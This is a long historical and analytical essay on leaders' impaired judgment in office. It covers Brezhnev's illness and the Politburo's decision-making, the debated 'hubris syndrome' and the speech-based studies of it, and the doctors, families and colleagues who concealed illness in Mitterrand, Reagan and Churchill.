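Chazov had his own part in the deception to explain when he published his memoir in 1992, by which time Brezhnev had become a figure of ridicule. The state had made Chazov a Hero of Socialist Labour in 1978 and given him the Lenin Prize in 1982. The bodyguard blamed medical staff and Brezhnev's closest associates for Brezhnev's dependence on drugs, but he was with Brezhnev every day and also had reason to blame someone else.

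Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, Brezhnev's foreign-policy aide, wrote that the sick leader had in effect handed foreign affairs to three ministers. But Chernyaev wrote in his diary for June 1977 that senior Politburo members and the aides, "chiefly Aleksandrov", decided whom Brezhnev would see and what he would talk about. Aleksandrov-Agentov may well be right about the ministers, but his account plays down his own influence.

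Chernyaev wrote his diary at the time and for himself, so hindsight did not distort it, but some of it was hearsay. The February 1975 entry in the Russian edition, *Советская политика 1972-1991 гг*, mentions rumours, on foreign radio and among ordinary people, that Brezhnev would not recover. Chernyaev was also disgusted with the regime he served. In *The Diary of Anatoly S Chernyaev 1977* he complained that television had been showing Brezhnev receiving 70th-birthday awards for almost a month, and doubted that anyone could watch without laughing at the country's leaders.

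Roy Medvedev's account of the clinical death reached a wide audience in 1988, when Mikhail Gorbachev's reformers benefited from blaming the country's troubles on Brezhnev. The Los Angeles Times (1988) covered his article alongside the corruption trial of Brezhnev's son-in-law, Yuri Churbanov. According to Deseret News' *Illness Impaired Brezhnev's Rule, Historian Says*, Medvedev wrote that Brezhnev could not work for three months after being revived, but in the book he gave two months. Neither figure is attributed to a named doctor or a record, so the 1976 episode is best treated as a serious illness of unknown cause.

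### Why his colleagues kept him

On 17 February 1975 the Politburo held an emergency session on "the work regime of Comrade Brezhnev". Dönninghaus and Savin quote the minutes, in which every member agreed that he must stop overworking, to preserve his health "in the interests of the party and the country". Officials wrote such minutes for the file, and unanimity was customary, so the wording doesn't show what individual members thought, but it does show that they all knew he was ill. They could have discussed who should succeed him, but the decision they recorded was about his working hours.

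Several of Brezhnev's colleagues gained from his weakness. Chernyaev noted on 1 January 1976 that Brezhnev used to mock Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, for his dull texts, lack of humour and taste for kefir over vodka. Now Brezhnev called him "Misha" and worried about how he was getting on in Cuba, where Suslov had led a delegation in Brezhnev's place. Ministers who had once needed Brezhnev's approval could decide more on their own. Roy Medvedev adds that corrupt officials around Brezhnev wanted him to keep appearing in public because his presence protected them.

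Moving against him was also dangerous. Dönninghaus and Savin found that Brezhnev kept personal control of appointments after he had given up almost everything else. In May 1977 the party's Central Committee dropped Nikolai Podgorny, the Soviet head of state, from the Politburo, and Brezhnev replaced him as head of state the next month. A colleague who raised Brezhnev's health would first have needed to assemble a majority in secret, as the plotters against Khrushchev had, and would have lost his job if he failed.

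Even if a plot had removed Brezhnev, no rule settled who would succeed him. American analysts expected Andrei Kirilenko, a senior party secretary, to take over, but Andropov and then Chernenko did. While Brezhnev lived, each possible successor could hope to win later, and none had to serve under a rival. Many Politburo members were also old and unwell, and might have hesitated to make illness a reason for dismissal.

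Chazov later wrote that he had warned Andropov about the damage the sedatives were doing, and that Andropov did not want to tell the whole Politburo because he feared a succession struggle. Chazov's account fits Andropov's incentives, but Andropov died in 1984, eight years before the memoir appeared, and could not give his own version. The account also does not fit easily with Brezhnev's notes about getting pills from Andropov. Andropov may have been trying to control the dose, or he may have been keeping Brezhnev content.

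### Forty-five minutes

Chernenko, who headed the party's general department, became Brezhnev's gatekeeper, deciding what reached him and passing on his answers. By November 1975, according to Chernyaev, even Politburo members could reach Brezhnev only through Chernenko. Secretaries stopped reporting calls from people they thought unimportant, or waited until the third or fourth attempt. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, telephoned on 7 January 1977 and waited three days for a reply, and the secretaries did not report some of his calls at all.

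At first, Brezhnev's decline delayed decisions. In September 1975 Chernyaev wrote that business had stopped because everything of any importance depended on Brezhnev. The leadership then began preparing decisions without him. A commission under one Politburo member studied a question and drafted the decision. Chernenko prepared the meeting and put the papers in front of Brezhnev, who chaired the session and signed. Meetings that had once lasted several hours shrank to 45 minutes, leaving little time for discussion. Aleksandrov-Agentov recalled that everyone could see Brezhnev wanted only to finish quickly and leave for his hunting lodge.

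Foreign policy passed to Andropov, foreign minister Andrei Gromyko and Dmitry Ustinov, who became defence minister in 1976. They knew their subjects far better than Brezhnev did by then. But each also judged proposals from his own organisation, and a Politburo member who disagreed had less than an hour to challenge a decision that a commission had already drafted. Their conflict of interest resembled Kissinger's on the night of the October 1973 alert, when he chaired a discussion of a complaint against himself, but theirs lasted for years.

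### Finishing the arms talks

Brezhnev was already ill when he made concessions to Ford at Vladivostok, where they agreed to limit each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers. The CIA memorandum *Brezhnev's Position* (15 January 1975) noted that he had accepted a small Soviet reduction and dropped the demand to count American nuclear aircraft based within reach of the Soviet Union. CIA analysts thought some Soviet officers might be dismayed, but they had no evidence that anyone had pressured him.

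The same analysts warned that if Brezhnev retired, the arms talks could become harder without "a preeminent leader" who badly wanted an agreement. He stayed, but Gromyko took charge of the talks in 1975, and the two sides needed more than four years to turn the Vladivostok terms into a treaty, SALT II. Brezhnev signed it with President Jimmy Carter in Vienna in June 1979, reading much of what he said from prepared papers.

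The timing fits the idea that his illness slowed the talks, because his withdrawal and Gromyko's promotion followed the collapse within months. There were other causes, though. The two sides disagreed about cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber. Ford did not want to close a controversial deal during the 1976 election, and in 1977 Carter proposed much deeper cuts, which Moscow rejected. A healthy Brezhnev would have faced the same difficulties, but he might have traded a bomber for a cruise missile sooner than Gromyko, who needed the defence ministry's agreement. The finished treaty still started from the limit of 2,400 and then lowered it to 2,250. Brezhnev's colleagues were able to complete, slowly, a policy he had already chosen.

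### Why Soviet troops did not invade Poland

In the summer of 1980, strikes in Poland produced Solidarity, a trade union with millions of members that was independent of the Polish Communist Party. The Soviet leaders wanted the Polish authorities to crush it. A Politburo commission under Suslov handled the crisis. In December 1980 the Soviet Union and its allies prepared military exercises around Poland that Western governments took for the start of an invasion, but they did not invade. At a Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981, whose minutes became public after the Soviet collapse, Andropov argued against sending troops even if Solidarity took power, partly because economic sanctions would follow. Suslov, Gromyko and Ustinov also opposed an invasion. Three days later General Wojciech Jaruzelski, Poland's leader, declared martial law.

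Jaruzelski later said that he had acted to prevent a Soviet invasion. The minutes make it unlikely that one was coming that month, although he may not have known this. Martial law hurt Moscow even without an invasion. Chernyaev (2022), in *The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev, 1982*, wrote that it had finally led the Italian Communists to declare that they were parting ways with Moscow. An invasion would presumably have hurt Moscow a good deal more.

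Brezhnev's illness seems to have made little difference to the Soviet decision not to invade Poland in 1981. He could barely get through a meeting by then, whereas he had been working day and night in 1968, when he sent troops into Czechoslovakia. This comparison counts against the idea that an ailing leader and his unelected ministers will be more reckless. It doesn't show that illness made Brezhnev cautious, because Poland was a larger country with a tradition of armed resistance, and an invasion would have been much bloodier. It is more informative to ask what his successor would have done. Andropov had himself argued against sending troops, so the Soviet Union would probably have stayed out under him too.

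A group without a strong leader can make a decision like the one not to send troops into Poland well. The ministers responsible for the army, the police and diplomacy could all see the drawbacks of intervening, and they only had to agree not to act. The same three ministers had led the way to the December 1979 decision to invade Afghanistan.

Such a group finds it harder to reverse a policy, because somebody has to tell a powerful minister that he was wrong. From 1976 the Soviet Union replaced its older missiles aimed at Western Europe with the mobile and more accurate SS-20. NATO decided in 1979 to base American missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Moscow went on deploying SS-20s even though they had led to this new threat. Gorbachev moved Gromyko out of the foreign ministry after Ustinov died, and in 1987 he agreed to destroy the missiles. By the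 late 1970s Brezhnev was too weak to overrule Ustinov, and nobody else had the authority. A healthy Brezhnev might have defended the missiles just as stubbornly.

Roy Medvedev would trace this to character, since he thought Brezhnev was indecisive and dependent on others long before he became seriously ill. The secretaries' log is evidence against part of that judgment, because in his first years in power Brezhnev personally called back people who had asked to speak to him and met provincial leaders constantly. But a hard-working man can still avoid quarrels with his ministers, so the log can't be used to refute Medvedev on that point. Dönninghaus and Savin conclude that the bureaucracy mostly made up for Brezhnev's absences, but that the system broke down more and more often from the late 1970s.

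### What foreign governments could tell

The CIA memorandum went to President Ford, Kissinger and Schlesinger, among others, three weeks after Brezhnev entered hospital. Its analysts had the right date for his admission, and they knew that he had spent much of December at a clinic or his country house while the public record showed a busy leader. But they underestimated how ill he was. They guessed at mild heart failure, admitted that they had no evidence, and strongly suspected that he was partly using the hospital as an excuse to cancel a trip to Cairo. Their best guess was that he would "resume the vigorous leadership" of recent years. The declassified text, which has gaps, lists the visit to Mongolia as part of an active winter and doesn't mention the breakdown on the train, which happened on a day when Ford had been with Brezhnev.

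They did better on the longer term, warning that his health might take a greater toll over the following months and erode his authority. But they thought he might then retire willingly, perhaps around the 1976 congress. They correctly judged that the senior members' self-interest made a seizure of power unlikely, but did not foresee that it could also keep Brezhnev in office after he had stopped leading.

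Outsiders could judge Brezhnev's general condition fairly well from film, but not its cause. In 1981 Time's *Ailing but Determined* described him speaking for only 22 minutes in Prague, when he had once spoken for three or four hours at Moscow congresses. His delivery was distorted, a problem that had first raised questions in 1974, and an ambulance had followed his car. Time's *Rumors of Brezhnev's decline* noted that reports over the years had said he had leukemia, emphysema and cancer of the jaw. The CIA had already found no evidence of leukemia in 1975, and the jaw cancer rumor probably began as an explanation for his distorted speech. Observers also misjudged how long he had left. He lived for another year after meeting the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, in November 1981, although an American journalist quoted by Roy Medvedev wrote that he sometimes looked during that meeting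 as if he might not last the day.

In the spring of 1982 rumours spread after Brezhnev returned from Tashkent. *Brezhnev: The Final Days*, a press article in the CIA's files, repeated an unconfirmed report that he had suffered a stroke at the airport and that aides had lifted him on to the plane. Later accounts instead describe a serious accident at an aircraft factory, where a walkway collapsed on him and broke his collarbone. Without official information, reporters watched his doctor, Chazov. Chazov cancelled a trip to England, and NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet puzzle deepens* reported that he had missed a press conference, apparently because of a broken leg. Three years later the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor's Exit Raises Fears on Chernenko* treated Chazov's sudden departure from Cleveland as a sign that Chernenko, then the Soviet leader, was gravely ill. Chernenko died within weeks, but Chazov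 could have left early for many other reasons.

On 7 November 1982 Brezhnev stood for several hours in bad weather to watch the parade in Red Square. According to Medvedev, foreign newspapers wrote that he looked better than usual. He died three days later.

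## Hubris syndrome: personality change in office without a known disease

A leader's judgment can also get worse in office when no stroke, dementia or drug explains it. In 2009 David Owen, a doctor and former foreign secretary, and Jonathan Davidson, a professor of psychiatry at Duke University, described one such change in the journal *Brain*. They called it hubris syndrome and asked in their paper's title whether it was "an acquired personality disorder". In their account, it appears after someone has held great power and leaves the person overconfident, reckless and contemptuous of advice. No official classification of diseases includes it. Owen has compared it with what the philosopher Bertrand Russell called the "intoxication of power".

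### The fourteen signs

Owen and Davidson listed 14 signs. Seven correspond to signs of narcissistic personality disorder, a lasting pattern of grandiosity and need for admiration that begins by early adulthood. Two more correspond to signs of other personality disorders. Bushnell (2014), in *Interview with the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, reprinted the list, which marks the remaining five as unique, meaning that no classification already contained them:

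1. The leader identifies with the nation or organisation so closely that he thinks its interests and his own are the same.
2. He speaks of himself in the third person or as the royal "we".
3. He is certain that history or God will vindicate him.
4. He is restless, reckless and impulsive.
5. He lets a "broad vision" of what is morally right override questions of practicality, cost and likely results.

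A leader meets the criteria for hubris syndrome if he shows at least three of the 14 signs, including at least one of the five not shared with other disorders. This threshold is low. Of the 364 possible sets of three signs, 280 meet it, and four leaders could all qualify without any two sharing a sign. Psychiatrists require five of nine signs to diagnose narcissistic personality disorder, so any two patients must share at least one.

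Some of the signs also nearly repeat each other. A leader who believes that he answers to history rather than to his colleagues has one sign. If he is also certain that history will vindicate him, he has a second, which is one of the five unique signs. The third he needs could be excessive confidence in his own judgment, which such a leader almost certainly has.

### Why other illnesses rule it out

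Owen (2008) wrote in *Hubris syndrome* that nobody should apply the term to a person with an existing mental illness or brain damage. Mania, stimulants and frontal lobe damage can all make someone grandiose and impulsive, so a doctor has to rule them out before attributing the change to power. The exclusion also makes the idea easier to test. A change caused by power should begin after the leader gains power and fade after he loses it. Under the exclusion, Wilson could not have had hubris syndrome after his stroke, nor could Eden and Kennedy while they were taking amphetamines, however grandiose their behavior.

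But ruling out disease depends on what historians know about a leader's health. If Wilson's doctor had hidden the stroke permanently, Wilson might have looked like a healthy man whom power had changed.

Owen and Davidson searched the biographies of US presidents since 1908 and of 26 UK prime ministers. The 26 must count some people more than once, because fewer than 20 held the office between 1908 and 2009. They judged that George W. Bush was the only president who had definitely had the syndrome. Among the prime ministers they named David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair. Owen's 2008 article had singled out the other four leaders but not Chamberlain. Owen and Davidson worked from published accounts and examined neither Bush nor Blair. Both men have defended the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the decision for which Owen criticises them most. Owen was also a former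 political opponent of Thatcher, having led a rival party in the 1980s.

### Counting "we" and "I"

Biographies reflect their authors' opinions, so researchers looked for evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the leader. Most have used speech. *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues, 2014) compared three British prime ministers: Thatcher and Blair, who Owen had said met the criteria, and John Major, who did not. The study used transcripts of Prime Minister's Questions, the regular session where members of parliament question the prime minister, because most of the answers are unscripted.

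Garrard and colleagues measured whether each word became more or less common the longer the speaker stayed in office. They also measured keyness, which is how much more often a word occurs in one set of texts than in another, and Shannon entropy, which is how unpredictable a speaker's words are. If each word makes up a share p of the text, entropy is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all the words. Someone who uses only two words, equally often, scores 1 bit, and someone who uses one of the two 90% of the time scores about 0.47. They reasoned that an impulsive speaker would become less predictable.

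Entropy rose and fell for all three prime ministers, but Thatcher's and Blair's trended consistently upward in the periods when they were supposedly hubristic. According to Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013), these periods were the end of Thatcher's time in office, when she was dividing her party, and the time before the invasion of Iraq under Blair. Researchers who look for dementia in speech usually expect language to become simpler. The rise also has a less medical explanation, since a prime minister who has to answer more kinds of objections, some from her own side, probably needs a wider range of words.

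The best-known measure is the we-to-I ratio, the number of times a leader says "we", "us" and "our" divided by the number of times he says "I", "me" and "my". The theory is that the ratio rises when a leader comes to identify himself with the country, because he says "we" where he would once have said "I".

Garrard and colleagues found that the keyness ratio of "we" to "I" was higher throughout Thatcher's and Blair's time in office than it ever was for Major. They treat this as support for hubris syndrome, but the fact that the difference was there from the start also counts against it. If power had changed Thatcher and Blair, they should have sounded more like Major at first and less like him later. The difference could simply reflect how these people talked, or how firmly they controlled their parties.

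The other results are hard to interpret because "I" and "we" can both count as symptoms, and few patterns of pronouns would have counted against the diagnosis. "I", "me" and "sure" became more common in Blair's answers over time, which fits excessive confidence, but a high share of "we" fits the royal "we". "We shall", perhaps the most regal phrase tested, became rarer in Thatcher's and Blair's speech over time, although the press release on Medical Xpress reported the opposite.

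### Four Hungarian prime ministers

Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, could better test for change over time, because two of the four prime ministers they studied served more than one term. They analysed 454 short replies and interventions in the Hungarian parliament from 1998 to 2018, choosing types of speech that a speechwriter was unlikely to have prepared. They counted both pronouns and verb endings, because Hungarian speakers usually drop the pronoun and mark "I" or "we" in the verb ending.

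| Prime minister and term | First-person pronouns counted | Plural pronouns | We-to-I ratio | Plural verb endings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viktor Orbán, 1998–2002 | 57 | 42% | 0.72 | 32% |
| Péter Medgyessy, 2002–2004 | 58 | 31% | 0.45 | 32% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2004–2006 | 26 | 23% | 0.30 | 30% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2006–2009 | 84 | 54% | 1.17 | 45% |
| Gordon Bajnai, 2009–2010 | 42 | 38% | 0.61 | 36% |
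| Viktor Orbán, 2010–2014 | 203 | 57% | 1.33 | 46% |
| Viktor Orbán, 2014–2018 | 229 | 54% | 1.17 | 40% |

The ratios in the table are calculated from the published percentages. In Orbán's first term, for example, 42% of these pronouns were plural and 58% singular, which gives a ratio of about 0.72. Some of the counts are very small, and Gyurcsány's first-term ratio depends on about six uses of "we".

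Orbán and Gyurcsány both used more plurals in their second term than in their first, and the difference is too large to explain by chance alone. Magyari and colleagues expected this of Orbán, because his party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and he used it to remove limits on his power. But Gyurcsány's ratio rose even more, during a troubled second term in which the press obtained a 2006 recording of him admitting that his government had lied about the economy, and he later lost his coalition partner. A leader under attack has good reason to say "we", since it spreads the blame. Magyari and colleagues concluded that long service may matter as well as great power, but data from two re-elected leaders cannot show which of these explanations is right.

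Orbán's ratio did not rise again in his third term, and his plural verb endings became slightly less common. Magyari and colleagues interpret this as hubris staying at its peak. His lead over the others was also smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. His pronoun use in his second term differed clearly only from Medgyessy's. He was only marginally ahead of Gyurcsány on verb endings until the researchers removed some outlying speeches.

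They also acknowledge that people of high status say "we" more often in general, but answer that their comparison group consisted of other prime ministers. This controls for the office, but not for the size of a leader's majority or his party's style. "We" can mean the cabinet, the party, the voters or the whole nation, and a count of pronouns doesn't distinguish these meanings. One of the paper's examples, Orbán's 2010 phrase "we, the Hungarians of the 21st century", could be read as a leader claiming to be the nation or as part of an ordinary victory speech.

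### Training a computer on company chiefs

There have been too few prime ministers for a large study, so some researchers have studied company chief executives instead. In *Linguistic Markers of CEO Hubris*, Akstinaite, Robinson and Sadler-Smith (2019) did not want to choose the hubristic executives themselves, so they searched 2,474 academic articles and found 35 whom scholars had described as possibly hubristic, then searched 250 web results and found 23. Fifteen names were on both lists. They used a program that counts words by category to compare these executives' speech with that of chief executives whom observers had judged not hubristic, and found consistent differences.

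Akstinaite, Garrard and Sadler-Smith (2022), in *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris*, replaced the fixed word categories with machine learning. An algorithm learns which patterns separate hubristic from non-hubristic speech, using samples that people have already marked, and is then tested on speech it has not seen. Unlike counting "we", this method can find patterns that no theory predicted. They report that the algorithms could tell the two kinds of speech apart.

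An algorithm like this can score well without detecting hubris. If one chief's interviews appear in both the training set and the test set, it may learn to recognise that chief or the industry he talks about. A fair test uses only chiefs whose words were kept out of the training set. A tone that seems to signal hubris may also be typical of the kind of text being studied. According to Akstinaite and colleagues, Craig and Amernic found an unusual tone in 193 letters to shareholders from three supposedly hubristic chiefs, but it turned out to be common in chief executives' letters generally.

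### Who decided that these leaders were hubristic?

All of these studies begin with leaders already called hubristic, so they can't show that the label was right. If a biographer had wrongly decided that Major was hubristic and Blair was not, an algorithm trained on that opinion would learn to detect people who talk like Major.

The problem is most serious in the British study. Owen, who had named Thatcher and Blair as cases, was one of the paper's four authors. One of the signs is using the royal "we", and Thatcher was famous for it. In 1989 she told reporters, "We have become a grandmother." If that habit contributed to her diagnosis, a high count of "we" confirms part of the description and adds little about her judgment. The Hungarian researchers had no independent assessment of Orbán and started from the hypothesis that he had hubristic traits.

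The company studies are less exposed to this problem because the researchers relied on journalists and business scholars to label the chiefs. But journalists and business scholars read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments. Both groups also tend to call a chief arrogant only after his company has failed. Akstinaite and colleagues themselves note that people usually recognise a leader's hubris only once the damage is apparent.

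Observers probably called these executives hubristic because of their takeovers and treatment of staff, not their use of pronouns. If the label were based only on hindsight, the two groups should have spoken alike, unless they also differed in industry, age or fame. The observers may therefore have noticed a real difference in style. To show that power caused the difference, researchers would need recordings from before the leaders took office and raters who did not know how the leaders' decisions had turned out.

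### Selten's case for recognition

*Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems* (Selten, 2023) makes the fullest argument for treating hubris syndrome as a diagnosis. Selten used a standard method from 1970 for deciding whether a psychiatric diagnosis is valid. The method uses a clinical description, laboratory findings, a way to exclude other disorders, follow-up of patients and studies of their families. He set aside the family studies as not very useful, since great power rarely comes to more than one member of a family.

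He thought Owen and Davidson's description very good but some of their signs too complicated, and he noticed that 12 of the 14 involve grandiosity. His own version has fewer parts:

- The person has gained substantial power or achieved overwhelming success.
- Afterwards, grandiosity appears or markedly increases.
- At least one of irresponsibility, impulsivity, recklessness or lack of planning also appears or markedly increases.

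Selten includes the third requirement because he thinks arrogant people do little harm unless they are also rash. His criteria fit the current edition of the World Health Organization's disease classification, which describes personality disorders by broad traits. They are an improvement because a leader can no longer qualify by meeting near-duplicate criteria, such as answering to history and expecting history's approval. They also require a change from the person's earlier behavior.

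Selten broadened the diagnosis in two other ways. A person can qualify through overwhelming success without holding power. Someone who already had a personality disorder can also receive the diagnosis, whereas Owen had limited it to people without mental illness who had seemed normal before they gained power. Including such people makes it harder to tell whether power changed a leader or the leader was already arrogant.

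For laboratory findings, Selten relied on the speech studies, despite their labelling problems. He found no systematic follow-up study. Owen (2010) said in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* that the syndrome tends to fade as leaders lose power, but Selten reports that, anecdotally, the lack of self-criticism often persists. Even real fading would be hard to interpret, because a retired prime minister cannot start a war and so has fewer chances to be reckless in public.

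### The objections

The overlap with narcissism troubled even Owen and Davidson, who proposed the syndrome. Owen told psychiatrists in a 2010 speech that they did not know exactly how the two were related. Selten separates them by age of onset. He argues that personality disorders begin by early adulthood, and that someone with exaggerated pride and contempt for others would have found it difficult to win elections or make a brilliant career. That seems too optimistic about voters and company boards, who can mistake grandiosity for vision. Power may also reveal traits that a politician hid while he needed votes. Ghaemi, Liapis and Owen (2016) point out in *The Psychopathology of Power* that a personality change of this kind could be real even if it is not distinct enough to be a separate disorder.

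Hubris syndrome is easier to confuse with other conditions than Selten suggests. He thinks it is not so hard to distinguish from hypomania, a milder form of mania with high energy and little need for sleep. But The Carlat Report, a psychiatry publication that discussed the syndrome on its podcast in July 2025, gave hypomania as an example of a condition that can mimic it and called the syndrome's criteria controversial. Telling the two apart requires knowing how a leader sleeps and whether his mood comes in episodes, which his staff may know but the public usually does not.

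A leader who thinks he is always right will not volunteer for an assessment, and the Goldwater rule bars psychiatrists from diagnosing him from a distance. Selten therefore suggests following successful young politicians and businesspeople who agree to take part before they reach the top, which would supply the missing evidence about what they were like beforehand. However, very few of them would ever lead a country, and those who did might withdraw as they became more sure of themselves. Selten also suggests having a group of experts watch heads of government who have held office for more than eight or ten years. This would be easier to organise, but the experts would have no earlier baseline and would know how every decision had turned out.

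The definition of hubris syndrome relies partly on hindsight. Its fourteenth sign, "hubristic incompetence", applies when things go wrong because the leader was too confident to worry about details, so a leader who neglected the details but was lucky would not show it. In May 1940 Winston Churchill rejected his foreign secretary's advice to explore peace terms with Germany, and he was confident of how history would judge him. Historians call this courage because Britain survived, but they might have called him reckless on the same evidence if Britain had fallen.

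People can also easily give a medical name to a decision they think was wrong. Owen argues that Bush and Blair were hubristic because they expected Iraqis to welcome the invaders as heroes and failed to plan for the aftermath. Two of the checks for blaming an illness, precedent and substitution, apply here. The House of Commons voted for the war by 412 to 149, and the US Senate had authorised force by 77 to 23, so many people whom power had not changed in this way supported it. The failure to plan is better evidence for Owen, because a more careful leader might have prepared for an insurgency even after deciding to invade. But officials and generals were also responsible for planning, and a bureaucracy can neglect it without anyone's personality having changed.

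Owen sometimes treats misconduct as a symptom. In *Psychiatry and politicians*, his 2011 afterword to a review of his work, he called contempt one of the more important signs of hubris and said that lying to Parliament was often a sign too. Such lying is wrong whether or not the liar has a syndrome, but a medical explanation may make it sound less like a choice.

Selten hopes that official recognition would encourage public discussion of whether a particular leader meets the criteria. That discussion would probably divide along party lines. The label could also be used against people without power. Under Brezhnev, Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", partly because they wanted to reform society. Smith and colleagues note that Donald Trump and other current leaders already attract controversial speculation about their mental state. Owen added chapters on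 Trump and Boris Johnson to his books, though Trump's doctors have declared him fit for office.

Selten found little response to hubris syndrome among mental health professionals, apart from a favourable one from the psychiatrist Gerald Russell. *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome*, on Owen's website, quotes Russell's conclusion that the description "may require further refinement" before it enters the recognised classifications. Owen has suggested that dopamine, testosterone and the stress hormone cortisol help to cause the change. Nobody has published measurements of these chemicals in a head of government before and after gaining power, so this remains a guess about leaders.

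### A vigorous leader in a crisis

The behaviour Owen describes would impair decisions differently from dementia or a stroke. A leader with dementia may forget a report within minutes, while a hubristic leader can understand, remember and explain it, and would probably do well on memory tests. He has trouble judging how likely his plan is to fail, listening to objections and changing course. In Owen's account, such leaders greatly overestimate what they will achieve and underestimate the risks.

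A leader with hubris syndrome has more energy than one weakened by illness. Brezhnev's ministers could take over decisions as he weakened, but a restless and confident leader takes decisions away from ministers and may act before anyone has finished checking the plan. Aides would find it hard to restrain a leader who writes his own orders and has stopped listening. Because he seems well, colleagues who object may look disloyal or timid, and he can replace them with people who agree with him.

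Owen therefore values advisers who can contradict a leader directly. He told The Conversation about "toe-holders", trusted people who hold a leader back, and credited the term to Louis Howe, Franklin Roosevelt's adviser. They help only while the leader keeps listening to them. According to The Psychologist, Owen and Davidson thought humour and a degree of cynicism protect a leader, but they placed their most immediate hope in political rules such as the two-term limit on US presidents. Selten wants a worldwide ban on holding power for more than eight years.

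The best argument for a term limit is that it applies to every leader, modest or arrogant, without a diagnosis that opponents could use as an insult. But it works slowly. Bush invaded Iraq 26 months after he took office, and Chamberlain's premiership lasted only three years. Franklin Roosevelt governed for 12 years, yet he was not among Owen and Davidson's cases. No study has found a threshold at eight years, the American limit. A powerful enough leader can also get the limit removed, as in 2018, when China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency.

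The four British prime ministers on the list had no term limit. Lloyd George lost office in 1922 when the Conservatives left his coalition, Chamberlain resigned in 1940 after many of his own party deserted him in a vote, and Thatcher lost the support of her cabinet in 1990. Blair left in 2007 under pressure from his party. Their colleagues removed them without a medical assessment, but only after they had made the decisions that Owen and Davidson would later criticise.

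## Who notices a leader's decline, and who hides it

The colleagues who removed Chamberlain and Thatcher were reacting to open quarrels over policy. An illness is easier to hide, and colleagues can act on it only if somebody notices and speaks up. A leader's doctor, family and personal staff see the leader most often, but they usually have the most to lose by speaking up. Ministers, legislators, reporters and foreign governments see the leader less, and some of them gain if the public thinks the leader is ill.

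### The doctor: François Mitterrand

A leader's doctor has the test results and can compare the leader's condition with a year earlier. But a doctor who speaks out breaches the patient's confidence and may lose his job and licence. Some doctors also serve under their patient. Sean Barbabella, President Donald Trump's physician, is a Navy captain, so Trump is his commander-in-chief. No US law requires presidents to publish their health records, and the president must approve whatever the White House releases (Binkley, 2026, *Trump spent 3 hours at Walter Reed*).

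When Mitterrand became president of France in 1981, he promised regular health bulletins. Georges Pompidou had died in office seven years earlier after hiding a blood cancer. In November 1981, specialists found that Mitterrand had prostate cancer that had spread to his bones. His doctor, Claude Gubler, kept signing bulletins that left it out. The public learned of the cancer in September 1992, after an operation, but not how long he had had it.

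Gubler published his full account, *Le Grand Secret*, in January 1996, days after Mitterrand died. He wrote that from late 1994 the president had been unable to do his job. A French judge stopped sales almost at once, a criminal court convicted Gubler of breaching medical secrecy, and the medical profession struck him off. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the permanent ban on the book had violated freedom of expression.

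Gubler is a strong witness on the cancer because he was admitting that he had helped to hide it. His claim that Mitterrand became unable to work is harder to check. Mitterrand governed with cancer for about 13 years, and Gubler thought him unable to work only for roughly the last six months. By then Édouard Balladur, a prime minister from the rival camp, was running most domestic policy, so there are few decisions by which to judge what Mitterrand could still do.

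### Family and close aides: Ronald Reagan

A leader's family see him when he is tired and has no briefing, and he may repeat a story or forget a name. But because they see him every day, they may miss a slow change. If they speak up, they risk losing his trust, and others may call them disloyal.

Reagan was president from 1981 to 1989, and doctors diagnosed his Alzheimer's disease in 1994. His son Ron wrote in a 2011 memoir that he had begun to worry about his father during the first term. He described watching his father flounder in an October 1984 debate with Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate. Ron's brother Michael rejected this and accused him of selling out their father to sell books. Ron wrote 17 years after the diagnosis, and he may have reinterpreted a bad night in light of it.

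Close aides know what a leader reads and how long he can concentrate, but those who are political appointees usually lose their jobs when he leaves office. In March 1987 the White House was in trouble over Iran-Contra, the secret sale of arms to Iran and the use of the profits to fund Nicaraguan rebels. Howard Baker, Reagan's new chief of staff, asked an adviser, James Cannon, how the White House was working. Staff told Cannon that Reagan was inattentive and didn't read his papers. Cannon suggested that Baker consider Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, under which others can declare a president unable to serve.

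The next day Baker's team watched Reagan in meetings and at lunch, found him alert and dropped the idea. The public learned of this from a book the following year. Like the senators at Wilson's bedside, Baker's team could rule out obvious confusion but not much else. The staff's complaints are not reliable either, because the scandal had just driven out their boss and they had reason to blame the president.

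In 1980 Reagan promised a reporter that he would step down if the White House physicians judged him unfit. Those physicians and senior aides later told the same reporter that they had noticed no mental decline during his presidency, according to a press account quoted in Language Log's *Early Alzheimer's signs in Reagan's speech*. The promise could work only if doctors who worked for him were willing to declare him unfit.

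### Ministers, legislators, reporters and foreign governments

Ministers see whether a leader can follow an argument and remember what the cabinet decided last week. If they speak up, they may bring down their own government or hand the job to a rival. On 23 June 1953 Winston Churchill, then 78 and prime minister, had a stroke at a dinner in Downing Street. His doctor, Lord Moran, drafted a bulletin that mentioned a disturbance of the circulation in the brain. Two senior ministers, Lord Salisbury and R. A. Butler, had him remove that phrase, and the public read that Churchill needed a complete rest. Anthony Eden, the expected successor, was in Boston for bile duct surgery, so Butler might have become prime minister if the truth had come out. Ambition therefore can't explain why he helped hide the stroke. Churchill recovered enough to make a successful speech that October, and he stayed in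 office until 1955.

Reporters see a leader mainly in public, and those who write about his health can lose access to him. In 1953 three newspaper owners who were friends of Churchill agreed to keep his stroke out of the press. Their reporters had little to do with that decision.

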